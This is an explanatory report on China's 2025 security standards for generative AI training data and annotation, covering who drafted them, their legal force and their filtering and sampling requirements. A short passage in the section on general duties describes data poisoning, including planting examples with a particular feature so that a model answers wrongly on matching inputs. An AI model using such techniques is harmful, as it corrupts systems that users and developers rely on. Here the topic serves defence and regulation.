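# Who drafted China's 2025 security standards for generative AI training data and data annotation, and what the standards require

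## What are the two standards, and what force do they have?

GB/T 45652-2025 and GB/T 45674-2025 are Chinese national standards on the data that companies use to train generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued both on 25 April 2025, and the standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652, the *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers how companies collect, clean and use training data. GB/T 45674, the *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers how people and automated tools label that data. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from either text. Their practical effect depends on the binding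 rules they help companies meet.

Developers train a generative model in stages. In pre-training, the model gains general knowledge from a very large body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on data from particular fields so that it can serve those fields. The official English title translates 优化训练 as "fine-tuning", but the Chinese term also includes alignment, for which GB/T 45652 requires data that fit human values or ethics.

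Annotation is the labelling of examples for a model to learn from. Annotators may pair a prompt with the response the model should learn to give, or score and rank several responses to the same prompt. GB/T 45674 separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to perform a task, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely to risky prompts. In the standard's appendix, a functional sample pairs a traveller's request for an introduction to Beijing with a description of the city, while a safety sample pairs a request for pirated software with a refusal that cites copyright law and suggests legal alternatives. Annotated data count as fine-tuning data under GB/T 45652, so both standards are relevant to a company that labels its own examples.

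GB/T 45652 applies to service providers, defined as organisations or people that offer generative AI to the public through an interface or an API (which lets other software call the model). Providers can use it to run their data work and assess themselves, and third-party bodies can use it to assess them. A laboratory that trains a model purely for its own research falls outside the definition because it does not offer the model to the public. GB/T 45674 applies to whoever organises the annotators and is directly responsible for the quality of the labels, which may be the AI company or a labelling contractor. Outside assessors and customers who order labelled data can use it as a reference when they inspect the work.

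### How a national standard comes about

A recommended national standard starts as a planned project. The Standardization Administration issues these projects in batches, listing for each the committee in charge, the drafting units (the organisations that help to write the text) and a deadline in months. A June 2025 notice, *国家标准化管理委员会关于下达2025年第五批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2025), listed 256 projects. In it, the Administration told the committees and main drafting units to coordinate, consult widely and finish on time.

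The committee for cybersecurity is TC260, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which proposed and administers both standards. TC260 opened the draft of GB/T 45652 to public comment from 3 April to 2 June 2024, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. Comment on GB/T 45674 closed on the same day. On 28 April, during the consultations, TC260's secretariat briefed companies on the drafts and encouraged them to join pilot trials, in which they would assess themselves with guidance from a technical support group. *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the briefing.

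In the final step, the two issuing bodies publish the text, which makes it a national standard. TC260 works close to the regulators throughout the process. SESEC reported that the speakers at TC260's September 2025 forum included the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation.

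### Recommended and mandatory, "shall" and "should"

Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB alone. One that is closely related to the two data standards is GB 45438-2025, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which the same two bodies issued on 28 February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that it has been in force since 1 September 2025 and sets out the technical detail of a binding regulation on labelling.

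GB/T standards impose no such duty themselves. But regulators frequently use them as the technical benchmark for judging compliance with binding laws such as the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The article covers a different standard but makes this point about national standards of this type generally. China Briefing adds that China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules instead. Standards therefore define much of how AI risk is assessed.

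Nobody has to follow either standard, but both use the word "shall" (应) often. In a recommended standard, "shall" marks a condition that a company must meet to pass an assessment against the standard, while "should" (宜) marks a recommendation. In GB/T 45652, the test of general security requirements has fifteen expected results, and a provider that misses any one of eleven of them fails. The other four are optional and correspond to "should" clauses. One of these is the screening of data for deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples to corrupt the model. The tests in GB/T 45674 contain no optional items, but the effect is similar because their expected results omit the standard's "should" clauses.

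Some of the "shall" clauses repeat duties that companies already have by law. For example, GB/T 45652 requires a provider that collects personal information to have the person's consent or another legal basis. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires this, whether or not the provider follows the standard.

### The Interim Measures and filing

Of China's binding rules, the two standards most directly support the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other state bodies issued on 10 July 2023. According to SESEC, GB/T 45652 corresponds to Article 7, on training data, and GB/T 45674 to Articles 8 and 19, on annotation.

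Article 17, on security assessment, corresponds to a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). It has the same issuing bodies and dates, and covers the whole service: training data, the model, and safeguards for users. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which providers have to file with the authorities. The standard is meant to support that filing, as well as testing and evaluation. According to SESEC's account of the 2024 draft, a provider going through algorithm filing must assess its security against these basic requirements and submit the report to the regulator. Although the standard is only recommended, a company that wants to file would therefore find it hard to treat as optional.

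The link between filing and the two data standards is looser. The introduction to GB/T 45654 states only that users "may" (可) combine it with GB/T 45674 when their focus is annotation, and with GB/T 45652 when their focus is pre-training and fine-tuning data. GB/T 45654 also has short chapters on both subjects, so a provider preparing to file will already find the core requirements there, including that all training data be filtered and that nobody review their own annotations. GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674 add detail for providers who want it or whose assessors expect it.

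The two data standards depend on GB/T 45654 more than it depends on them, because both use it to establish what counts as harmful content. GB/T 45674, the annotation standard, lists it as a normative reference, so nobody can apply GB/T 45674 properly without it. GB/T 45652 lists it only in the bibliography, but relies on it in a note defining the content a provider has to keep out.

### The 31 risk categories

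Appendix A of GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Illegal and unhealthy information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Content contrary to socialist core values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; harm to the national image; separatism; terrorism; violence and pornography; false and harmful information | Yes |
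| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | Yes |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property; disclosure of trade secrets; unfair competition | Yes |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; damage to reputation; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information | Yes |
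| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Content grossly at odds with scientific knowledge; content of no help to the user | No |

The standards group the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4 together as illegal and unhealthy information (违法不良信息). Providers measure how much of it a data source contains to decide whether the source is clean enough to use. Every bad sample counts equally, whether it is a pirated novel or a call to overthrow the government. The category is also open-ended, because each of the four groups ends with a catch-all such as "other" discriminatory content or anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

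Plain scientific error does not count towards that measure, but it matters for safety annotation, where GB/T 45674 refers to the main risks of the whole appendix. In one of its samples, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good example response explains why the machine is physically impossible, while the bad one, which the standard assigns to A.5, gives building instructions.

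The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated several of these documents. One is the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of February 2024, the TC260 document from which GB/T 45654 was developed. In its introduction, CSET wrote that other countries share the concerns about algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, but that the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet. CSET was more explicit in its introduction to the drafts of the two data standards, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*. It wrote that "safety" in these drafts includes the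 censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in a bad light.

Chinese has one term, 安全 (ānquán), for both safety and security. The official English titles use "security", but CSET mostly prefers "safety" because it sees GB/T 45654 as dealing mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate attack. Both words apply to GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674. Encrypting data in transit is security in the ordinary English sense, and teaching a model to refuse a dangerous request is safety.

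### Use since November 2025

SESEC's *SACTC260 Standards List* (2026) shows that all three standards were on TC260's list in April 2026 and that the two data standards still had the GB/T prefix. Industry associations have started to cite the standards in their own guides. CSAC's *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), a guide to offering generative AI to minors, cites all three as normative references. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guide to lawful annotation, cited GB/T 45674 as a normative reference in August 2025, before that standard took effect.

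These citations are modest evidence of uptake. Both guides are group standards, issued by associations rather than the state. Several drafters on CSAC's list are also named in the forewords of the national standards, so the citations are not fully independent. They also don't show that a regulator or assessor has checked any company's data against the national standards.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. On 10 April, the CAC released interim measures on "humanised" interactive AI services, according to DLA Piper. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that AI companion services above certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, must now undergo CAC security assessments. The two data standards remain recommendations, but these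 developments may indirectly give them more weight, because more compulsory assessments mean that assessors need a benchmark for training data more often.

In the introduction to its English version of GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), CSET called it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies produce new models. CSET was writing only about GB/T 45654, but the same pressure plausibly affects compliance with GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674, because careful data work also takes time and money.

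TC260 posted the official Chinese text of GB/T 45654 on its website on 30 June 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cites the national public service platform for standards information, which also catalogues other national standards, as the official source for GB/T 45654. MLex, a regulatory news service, hosts complete copies of the published Chinese texts of GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674. CSET's English versions of those two translate the 2024 drafts, so they don't include any later changes the drafters made before April 2025.

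## Who drafted the standards, and who led the work?

Three state institutions head the drafting lists of both standards: Zhongguancun Laboratory, CNCERT/CC (China's national computer emergency response team) and CESI (the China Electronics Standardization Institute). Zhongguancun Laboratory comes first in GB/T 45652, on training data, and CNCERT/CC comes first in GB/T 45674, on annotation. The first people named are Xu Ke (徐恪) in GB/T 45652 and Zhang Zhen (张震) in GB/T 45674. Neither foreword names a leader, so the evidence for who led the work is indirect.

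### The drafting units

GB/T 45652 lists 28 drafting units and GB/T 45674 lists 41. Since 22 are on both lists, there are 47 drafting units in total. The forewords don't group the units, so the grouping below is approximate, especially for companies that work in several fields.

| Kind | On both lists | Only GB/T 45652 (training data) | Only GB/T 45674 (annotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bodies and laboratories | Zhongguancun Laboratory; CNCERT/CC; CESI | None | CNCERT/CC Jiangsu Branch; Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center; Guangdong Information Security Evaluation Center |
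| Police bodies | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | None | AI Security Research Center of the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau |
| Universities and academies | Peking University; Tsinghua University | Beijing Institute of Technology; Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Institute of Automation; CAS Institute of Computing Technology | Zhejiang University; Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications; CAS Institute of Information Engineering |
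| AI, internet and device companies | Baidu; Alibaba Cloud; Ant Group; Huawei Cloud; Kuaishou; iFlytek; 01.AI; RealAI; Lenovo; Xiaomi; Ezviz | Alibaba (Beijing) Software Services; ModelBest | SenseTime; OPPO; Magic Data (晴数智慧); Yuanjian (远鉴); Heshuju (核数聚); Meiyou (美柚); Lingxing (领行); Manyun (满运) |
| Security and telecom companies | China Mobile; China Telecom's security subsidiary; Qihoo 360; Topsec; Shu'anxing (数安行) | Venustech (Beijing subsidiary) | Venustech (parent group); AsiaInfo (Chengdu); Tongtech's network security subsidiary (东方通网信); Chang'an Communication Technology |

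Companies make up about two-thirds of each list of drafters, with 19 of 28 for training data and 28 of 41 for annotation. Many of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and 01.AI, build or sell generative models, so they helped write rules that apply to their own data.

The annotation list includes a wider range of businesses. Lingxing runs a ride-hailing service, Manyun a freight platform and Meiyou a women's health app. Lingxing, Manyun and Heshuju are based in Jiangsu province, and CNCERT/CC's Jiangsu branch is on the same list. The branch may have brought in local companies, although the foreword doesn't explain how any unit joined.

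The count of 22 shared units is by legal entity. Venustech, a security company, is on both lists through different entities, so it does not count as shared. Alibaba has two entities on the training-data list and one on the annotation list.

Several of China's best-known AI developers are not listed as drafting units of either data standard. DeepSeek and MiniMax are listed only for the companion standard, GB/T 45654, and Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) are not listed for any of the three. These companies may still have influenced the standards, because any company could comment on the drafts. No foreign company is on any of the three lists.

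### The three leading institutions

CNCERT/CC monitors threats to China's networks and coordinates the response to security incidents. It answers to the CAC, the internet regulator. CESI is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also hosts TC260's secretariat, which helps explain its place near the top of both lists. Zhongguancun Laboratory is a state-backed institution in Beijing that works on network and information security. The forewords do not name an authority that oversees the laboratory.

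Technical institutions under three of the seven state bodies that issued the Interim Measures took part in the drafting. The three bodies are the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Ministry of Public Security, whose Third Research Institute is on both lists. None of the seven is itself a drafting unit.

The three leading institutions are also near the top of the list of 41 drafting units for GB/T 45654. CESI is first, CNCERT/CC second and Zhongguancun Laboratory fourth, after Zhejiang University. Of the 22 units that the two data standards share, all but Xiaomi, Ezviz and Shu'anxing are also on this list.

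### From the 2024 drafts to the published standards

TC260 published both drafts on 3 April 2024. The annotation draft, in CSET's translation, already named CNCERT/CC, CESI and Zhongguancun Laboratory as drafting units, in that order, but left the space for individual drafters blank. The training-data draft, completed on 28 March, listed both the units and the individuals as "to be determined based on actual circumstances", again in CSET's translation.

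Over the following year, the annotation standard's list of drafting units grew from three to 41, while the first three kept their order. So most of the companies joined the list after a draft existed. Some may have helped earlier without being credited, but the draft is good evidence that the three state institutions started the annotation work.

Foreign companies could comment on the drafts through public consultations, which ran until 2 June. The information and communication technology and cybersecurity working groups of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China submitted comments on the annotation draft on 31 May. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024) reports that members made recommendations on inconsistencies and unclear guidelines, but doesn't list the recommendations. The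 final text omits the draft's preference for Chinese-made annotation platforms, though nothing shows whether the Chamber's comments influenced that change.

The support group for the pilot trials was to run training and question sessions, according to SESEC's account of the secretariat's briefing for companies. SESEC expected the trials to reveal practical problems that would inform later revisions. It did not name any participating companies or report any results.

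The date of the briefing is doubtful. SESEC gives it as 28 April 2024, but the same account mentions a draft of GB/T 45654 published on 23 May. CSET's database of AI rules dates that draft to 17 May, also after 28 April. SESEC described the consultations as still open, so it probably wrote the account between 23 May and 2 June. Either the briefing took place in May, or SESEC added later news to an account of an April meeting.

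At the briefing, the lead drafter of the annotation standard, whom SESEC didn't name, set out four plans for revision, none of them imminent:

- to extend the standard from annotators to the creators of datasets;
- to clarify how it relates to the other two standards;
- to add requirements on where data come from;
- to improve the methods for checking annotations and adapt them to the wider scope.

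The published standard includes only part of this. It now cites GB/T 45654 as a normative reference, and it tightens manual checking by requiring checkers who did not work on the batch. But it still applies to those who organise annotation, and it has no requirements for sourcing data. The other plans may be meant for a future edition.

### The people

GB/T 45652 lists 57 main drafters and GB/T 45674 lists 78. Thirty-four names appear on both lists, for a total of 101 different names. Each row below lists names in the order they appear in the forewords, and shared names follow the order in GB/T 45652.

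| List | Main drafters |
|---|---|
| Both standards (34) | Xu Ke 徐恪, Yao Long 姚龙, Zhang Zhen 张震, Liu Yong 刘勇, Tan Zhixing 谭知行, Xie Anming 谢安明, Xu Xiaogeng 许晓耕, Hao Chunliang 郝春亮, Zhang Yanting 张妍婷, Guo Jianling 郭建领, Gu Chen 谷晨, Ye Xiaojun 叶晓俊, Jiang Weiqiang 江为强, Li Jiakun 李家锟, Peng Juntao 彭骏涛, Zheng Hongdong 郑鸿咚, Wang Haitang 王海棠, Zhang Xiangzheng 张向征, Liu Junhua 刘俊华, Li Fengfeng 李峰风, Liu Yuhong 刘玉红, Liu Nan 刘楠, Lin Guanchen 林冠辰, Wang Yan 王龑, Luo Hongwei 落红卫, Zhang Feng 张峰, Sun Xudong 孙旭东, Du Jinhao 杜金浩, Guan Ming 管铭, Wang Shijin 王士进, Zhao Lili 赵丽丽, Wang Wenyu 王文宇, Ding Zhiguo 丁治国, Jiang Faqun 蒋发群 |
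| Only GB/T 45652 (23) | Li Qi 李琦, Yang Guang 杨光, Cui Tianyu 崔天宇, Xue Zhihui 薛智慧, Jiang Wen 姜文, Tian Tian 田天, Liang Wei 梁伟, Wang Huadong 汪华东, Hong Yanqing 洪延青, Zhu Guibo 朱贵波, Meng Yao 孟遥, Tan Yingshui 谭映水, Xu Shizhen 徐世真, An Peng 安鹏, Yu Yang 于阳, Sun Yong 孙勇, Guo Jiexin 郭洁昕, Wu Jianliang 吴建亮, Wang Xia 王霞, Wang Jinqiao 王金桥, Gao Boya 高博雅, Sheng Qiang 盛强, Wu Bowen 吴博文 |
| Only GB/T 45674 (44) | He Min 贺敏, Chen Zhong 陈钟, Ren Kui 任奎, An Qing 安勍, Hu Ying 胡影, Ji Cheng 嵇程, Lei Xiaofeng 雷晓锋, Dai Jiao 戴娇, Zhang Qingqing 张晴晴, Zhang Yong 张勇, Luo Lei 罗磊, Liao Shuangxiao 廖双晓, Jiang Hui 蒋慧, Zhao Yun 赵云, Chen Yang 陈洋, Zhang Xia 张夏, Bao Chenfu 包沉浮, Meng Fanqin 孟凡芹, Cui Tingting 崔婷婷, Yu Hanyang 余瀚洋, Zang Jiaojiao 臧娇娇, Ding Xin 丁欣, Han Han 韩晗, Hu Songzhi 胡嵩智, Xu Yiyue 徐怡悦, Zhang Tianyi 张天奕, Huang Zhe 黄喆, Liu Jun 刘俊, Zhou Xue 周雪, Zheng Rong 郑榕, Liu Dong 刘栋, Luo Xupeng 罗旭鹏, Ma Mengna 马梦娜, Tian Weili 田伟丽, Hu Yue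 胡月, Huang Penghua 黄鹏华, Zhang Xiaomin 张小敏, Zhang Zhongwei 张中维, Zhou Cheng 周城, Li Gen 李根, Li Xiaoru 李笑如, Zhang Bingsheng 张秉晟, Wang Hejun 王和俊, Liu Dongbin 刘洞宾 |

Twenty of the 34 shared names are also among the 84 main drafters of GB/T 45654. These counts assume that a name written with the same characters belongs to the same person, which is very likely for an unusual name such as Luo Hongwei (落红卫) but less certain for a common one such as Liu Yong (刘勇) or Zhang Feng (张峰).

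The forewords don't give the individual drafters' affiliations, and a matching name on a university website is weak evidence by itself. Two drafters have plausible matches. Xu Ke, the first drafter listed for the training-data standard, is probably the computer science professor described on Tsinghua University's page *徐恪教授*. Tsinghua is a drafting unit of all three standards, which supports the match. The professor has three degrees from Tsinghua, including a 2001 doctorate, and works on internet architecture and routing.

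The evidence is stronger for Ren Kui (任奎), eleventh on the annotation list. Zhejiang University's *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, a profile of its cybersecurity research centre, names Ren Kui as head and Qin Zhan (秦湛) as a contact. Both names are among the first eight drafters of GB/T 45654, which lists Zhejiang University as its third drafting unit. The profile also links the university's cybersecurity school to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology laboratory for standardising information security and privacy technology.

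### Does the order of names show who led?

The order of the names probably reflects contribution, seniority or the order of the drafting units, because it follows neither of the two usual neutral arrangements in Chinese, alphabetical order and surname stroke count. Comparing several lists helps to show which explanation is right.

A fourth list comes from *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft guide to the secure use of AI that TC260's secretariat issued in January 2026. CESI is the first drafting unit for both the guide and GB/T 45654. The table gives each person's position on the four lists.

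| Drafter | GB/T 45652 (Zhongguancun Laboratory first) | GB/T 45674 (CNCERT/CC first) | GB/T 45654 (CESI first) | 2026 guide (CESI first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Ke 徐恪 | 1 | 7 | 19 | – |
| Yao Long 姚龙 | 2 | 18 | 55 | – |
| Zhang Zhen 张震 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Liu Yong 刘勇 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Tan Zhixing 谭知行 | 5 | 2 | 53 | – |
| Li Qi 李琦 | 6 | – | 56 | 25 |
| Hao Chunliang 郝春亮 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
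| Zhang Yanting 张妍婷 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| He Min 贺敏 | – | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Yao Xiangzhen 姚相振 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The order of names changes with the lead institution. Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting are the first three names on both lists that CESI heads. Zhang Zhen moves to first place where CNCERT/CC leads, and Xu Ke moves to first place where Zhongguancun Laboratory leads. The simplest explanation is that the lead institution lists its own people or close collaborators first. If so, Zhang Zhen probably represents CNCERT/CC, and Yao, Hao and Zhang Yanting probably represent CESI. Xu Ke may have a role at Zhongguancun Laboratory as well as the likely Tsinghua post.

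Tan Zhixing, Yang Guang, Yao Long and Li Qi hold places 53 to 56 on the GB/T 45654 list, and all four are among the first nine on the training-data list. They may well come from one institution, or from two that work together, and Zhongguancun Laboratory is the obvious candidate.

The order of the units is therefore fairly good evidence of which institution led, particularly for the annotation standard, where the 2024 draft supports it. The order of the people is weaker evidence, because someone may be listed first for seniority as well as for work on the text, and one person may have managed the project while others wrote most of the clauses. Zhang Zhen is the most likely candidate for the unnamed lead drafter at the briefing, but SESEC's account doesn't confirm it. The official drafting explanations (编制说明) would be better evidence, since Chinese standards committees normally use them to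 record how a text was made and who did what.

Only Liu Yong and Zhang Zhen are among the first six names on all three standards. Whatever their formal roles, they are the most likely to have linked the three projects. Liu Yong is a very common name, however, so it may not refer to the same person each time.

Eight of the 51 drafters of the 2026 guide are also listed as drafters of both data standards: Hao Chunliang, Zhang Yanting, Zhang Zhen, Guo Jianling, Gu Chen, Peng Juntao, Luo Hongwei and Lin Guanchen. Four more are listed for one of the two. Zhang Zhen, He Min, Hao Chunliang, Guo Jianling and Luo Hongwei also helped draft CSAC's 2025 guide to offering generative AI to minors.

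The 2026 guide covers the use of AI across the economy, and its drafting units include two large state banks and data centres for health, education and emergency management. ByteDance has since joined TC260's drafting work on AI security through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, which is also a drafting unit for the guide. The guide lists both data standards as normative references and refers developers to them for labelling and cleaning training data. Zhongguancun Laboratory is again a drafting unit, but the named drafters do not include Xu Ke, Yao Long or Tan Zhixing.

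## What does GB/T 45652 require of training data?

GB/T 45652 covers the collection, pre-processing and use of training data. At each stage, a provider must keep harmful content out and record what it did. Clause 4 sets general duties, clause 5 covers pre-training data, and clause 6 adds rules for fine-tuning data. Clause 7 lists 50 expected results for assessors to check, 40 compulsory and 10 optional.

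### General duties

A provider needs a written security policy for its training data. The policy has to cover who protects the data and how the provider classifies and grades it, secures data processing and responds to incidents. The provider also has to back up stored data, encrypt data in transit and control access. During training, it has to keep batches of data separate and label them so that it can trace their content later.

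The provider must regularly assess the security of its data, and train and examine staff in key posts. It must also assess whether the data are authentic, although the standard doesn't define authenticity or describe a method.

The provider must have rules on what data it deletes, an approval step for deletions and a log of them. It also has to delete people's information within a set time when they ask. These requirements cover stored data but not the trained model. Yi and Yang (2026), in *Research on the Standardization of Data Security Risk Assessment*, point out that training may fix data in a model's parameters, so deleting the original data may not remove the risk. A provider could pass the deletion test while its model still reproduces someone's details.

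The four optional general duties are:

- to make deleted data unrecoverable, for example by overwriting them;
- to set up a dedicated data security team and a department to supervise it;
- to run data processing on systems that meet at least level 3 of the state's graded cybersecurity protection scheme;
- to detect poisoned data, then repair or remove them.

The standard describes two forms of poisoning. An attacker may add many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make the model worse overall, or add examples with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong answers on inputs with that feature. The check for poisoning is optional, which is surprising because SESEC described protection against poisoning as one of the aims of the 2024 draft. Detection may be too unreliable to require, since planted examples can look ordinary.

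Binding rules may already cover data poisoning for some services. The December 2025 draft of the CAC's measures on humanised interactive AI included a requirement for providers to clean their training data and prevent poisoning, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

### Collecting data

The records a provider needs depend on where the data come from.

| Source | What the provider has to do |
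|---|---|
| Websites | Record the URL |
| Open-source datasets | Follow the licence or obtain authorisation |
| Other organisations or people | Record the dataset's name and source; keep the contract, licence or authorisation; review the data and the supplier's commitments and evidence |
| Users of the service | Keep the user's authorisation; record the service's name and an identifier for the user |

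For personal information, the clause allows either consent or another legal basis, but the test checks for a record of the person's authorisation. A provider relying on another legal basis would have no such record, so on a literal reading it would fail the test despite meeting the requirement.

GB/T 45652 prohibits collecting data that others have clearly put off limits. It contains no rule telling companies to avoid crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, though Yi and Yang write that it does. Its rule on recording URLs implies that providers collect from websites. GB/T 45654 explains the prohibition in more detail. In CSET's translation, the prohibition covers pages that a site has closed to crawlers through the Robots Exclusion Protocol (robots.txt) and personal information that someone has refused to release.

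XJTLU's *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), an article by a lawyer at Bangsheng Law Firm, similarly advises providers to respect robots.txt, limit their traffic and avoid bypassing technical protections. It cites GB/T 45654 and the annotation standard but not GB/T 45652.

**The 5% limit.** A provider must assess each source when it collects data. If more than 5% of the content is illegal and unhealthy information, the provider must not collect from that source. The standard sets no minimum sample size for this assessment. A source with 8% such content would pass a check of 100 random items nearly one time in five, but would almost never pass a check of 1,000.

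GB/T 45652 requires each type of training data to come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. Code, images, audio and video are separate types, and so is text in each language. A provider could still take 99% of a type from one source and 1% from another.

The 1% floor on each source's share also limits each type of data to 100 sources. GB/T 45652 doesn't define a source, but GB/T 45654 gives a domain name, a data provider and an open-source dataset as examples. A web crawl normally covers far more than 100 domains, so if each domain counts as a source, an AI provider would have to discard most of the crawl to comply.

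The test suggests a looser reading. It applies the 1% floor to each "kind" of source (每种), while the requirement applies it to each source (每个), and it puts the rule under a heading about open-source datasets. If websites count as one kind of source, a crawl of any size could pass. But a provider that took 0.5% of its text from users would then fail, because users are another kind. The standard doesn't settle which reading is right. GB/T 45654 requires multiple sources but sets no 1% floor, so it avoids the problem.

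### Preparing data for training

After collection, the provider samples the data again and must not train on any source that exceeds the 5% limit. It must then filter all the remaining data for illegal and unhealthy information, using methods such as keywords, classification models and manual checks, and record the results.

For text, providers need keyword lists and a classification model that recognises private or sensitive information. For images, audio and video, they need filters for harmful content and intellectual property infringement. Providers that use several languages must build separate tools for each one and check that any translated data is as safe as the original. The standard recommends, but does not require, filtering methods that take account of each language's grammar and context.

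Each sample needs metadata that show its origin, such as a URL or dataset name. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* lists traceable training data among the "granular auditability obligations" that China's AI standards create. For data from users, the metadata must include a user identifier, while another clause recommends removing identifying details from personal information. A provider can do both by using a pseudonymous identifier and storing the key separately, as the standard recommends.

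On intellectual property, the provider needs a policy, a person in charge and a working channel for complaints. Its user agreement has to explain the risks of using generated content. The provider must not train on data that it finds to infringe someone's rights.

The Supreme People's Court's first guidelines on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, don't resolve whether training on copyrighted works is itself an infringement, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). The clause applies most clearly to pirated copies, and its effect on lawfully obtained works depends on how the courts answer that question.

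### Using data for training

A provider that trains on foreign data must include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch. The standard gives no figure, and the test requires only a record of a reasonable mix. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" (境外) includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

How demanding this rule is depends on what "batch" means. In machine learning, a batch is usually the small group of examples that a model processes in one step. Since the standard requires providers to isolate and label batches, the term probably refers to something larger here, such as the data for one round of training. In that case, a provider could still process foreign data separately within a round.

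The provider must also reduce the chance that users induce the model to produce risky content, for example by filtering out data it has already identified as risky. Before displaying any training data, the provider must assess whether doing so is necessary and safe.

### Extra rules for fine-tuning data

All the rules for pre-training data, including the 5% limit and the 1% floor, also apply to fine-tuning data. Clause 6 adds checks for factual errors, unsuitable wording and data that don't fit the purpose of the fine-tuning. In specialised fields, the provider must also follow the industry's rules and check for misleading, invented or altered content. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, using data with industry certification.

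A provider that trains on the output of an AI service has to record which company's service produced the data, which version it used, when it obtained the data, and an identifier for the data. It also has to assess the risk of hallucination, meaning false content that a model presents as true, and deal with errors that could mislead the new model. Clause 6 doesn't address whether the AI service's terms allow its output to be used for training.

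These records matter for distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The standard recommends checking data, such as distillation data, prompts and annotated data, for conflicts with human values or ethics. This check is optional, but alignment data must fit those values. To test compliance with that requirement, assessors look for a commitment in the provider's policy and an explanation of its choice of data. The standard doesn't define human values, so the provider has wide discretion.

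Clause 6.1 requires providers to record and publish the history of fine-tuning data that they revise over several rounds, including when and how they changed the data. The test checks only the records, so a provider could pass without publishing anything. The clause also doesn't specify where to publish the history or how detailed it must be.

GB/T 45652 requires filtering to remove all known risk content from fine-tuning data. This conflicts with safety annotation, which depends on risky prompts, and the standard makes no exception for such data. Assessors would probably have to judge these examples by the response rather than the prompt, but examples that include a bad response for comparison would still fail.

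Researchers have started to automate some checks on fine-tuning data. In *MASCRDM*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) list GB/T 45652 among 13 laws, codes and standards they reviewed for an experimental system of AI agents. One agent checks each batch for bias before the model trains on it, then rewrites biased examples or reduces their training weight to 0.3. Reducing the weight would not satisfy the standard, which requires providers to remove discriminatory content. Compared with the official list of risks, the system adds sexual orientation and physical appearance but omits region and occupation.

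### How the tests work

Suppose a provider samples 1,000 posts from an online forum it is considering as a source and finds illegal and unhealthy information in 62 of them. It must reject the forum because the rate, 6.2%, is above the 5% limit. An assessor later reviews at least 10% of the provider's source records to check whether it followed the rule, but does not have to sample the sources again.

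The provider eventually assembles a training set of 10 million items. The assessor then runs two checks on the finished set:

- **Manual check.** People examine at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be free of risk content. In a sample of 4,000, at most 160 items may contain it.
- **Automated check.** Keywords, classification models or similar tools examine at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be free of risk content. In a sample of 1,000,000, at most 20,000 items may contain it.

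The set must pass both. GB/T 45654 uses the same thresholds but applies them to each medium separately, so a provider that trains on text and images needs at least 8,000 manual checks. GB/T 45652, although more specialised, requires only 4,000 in total.

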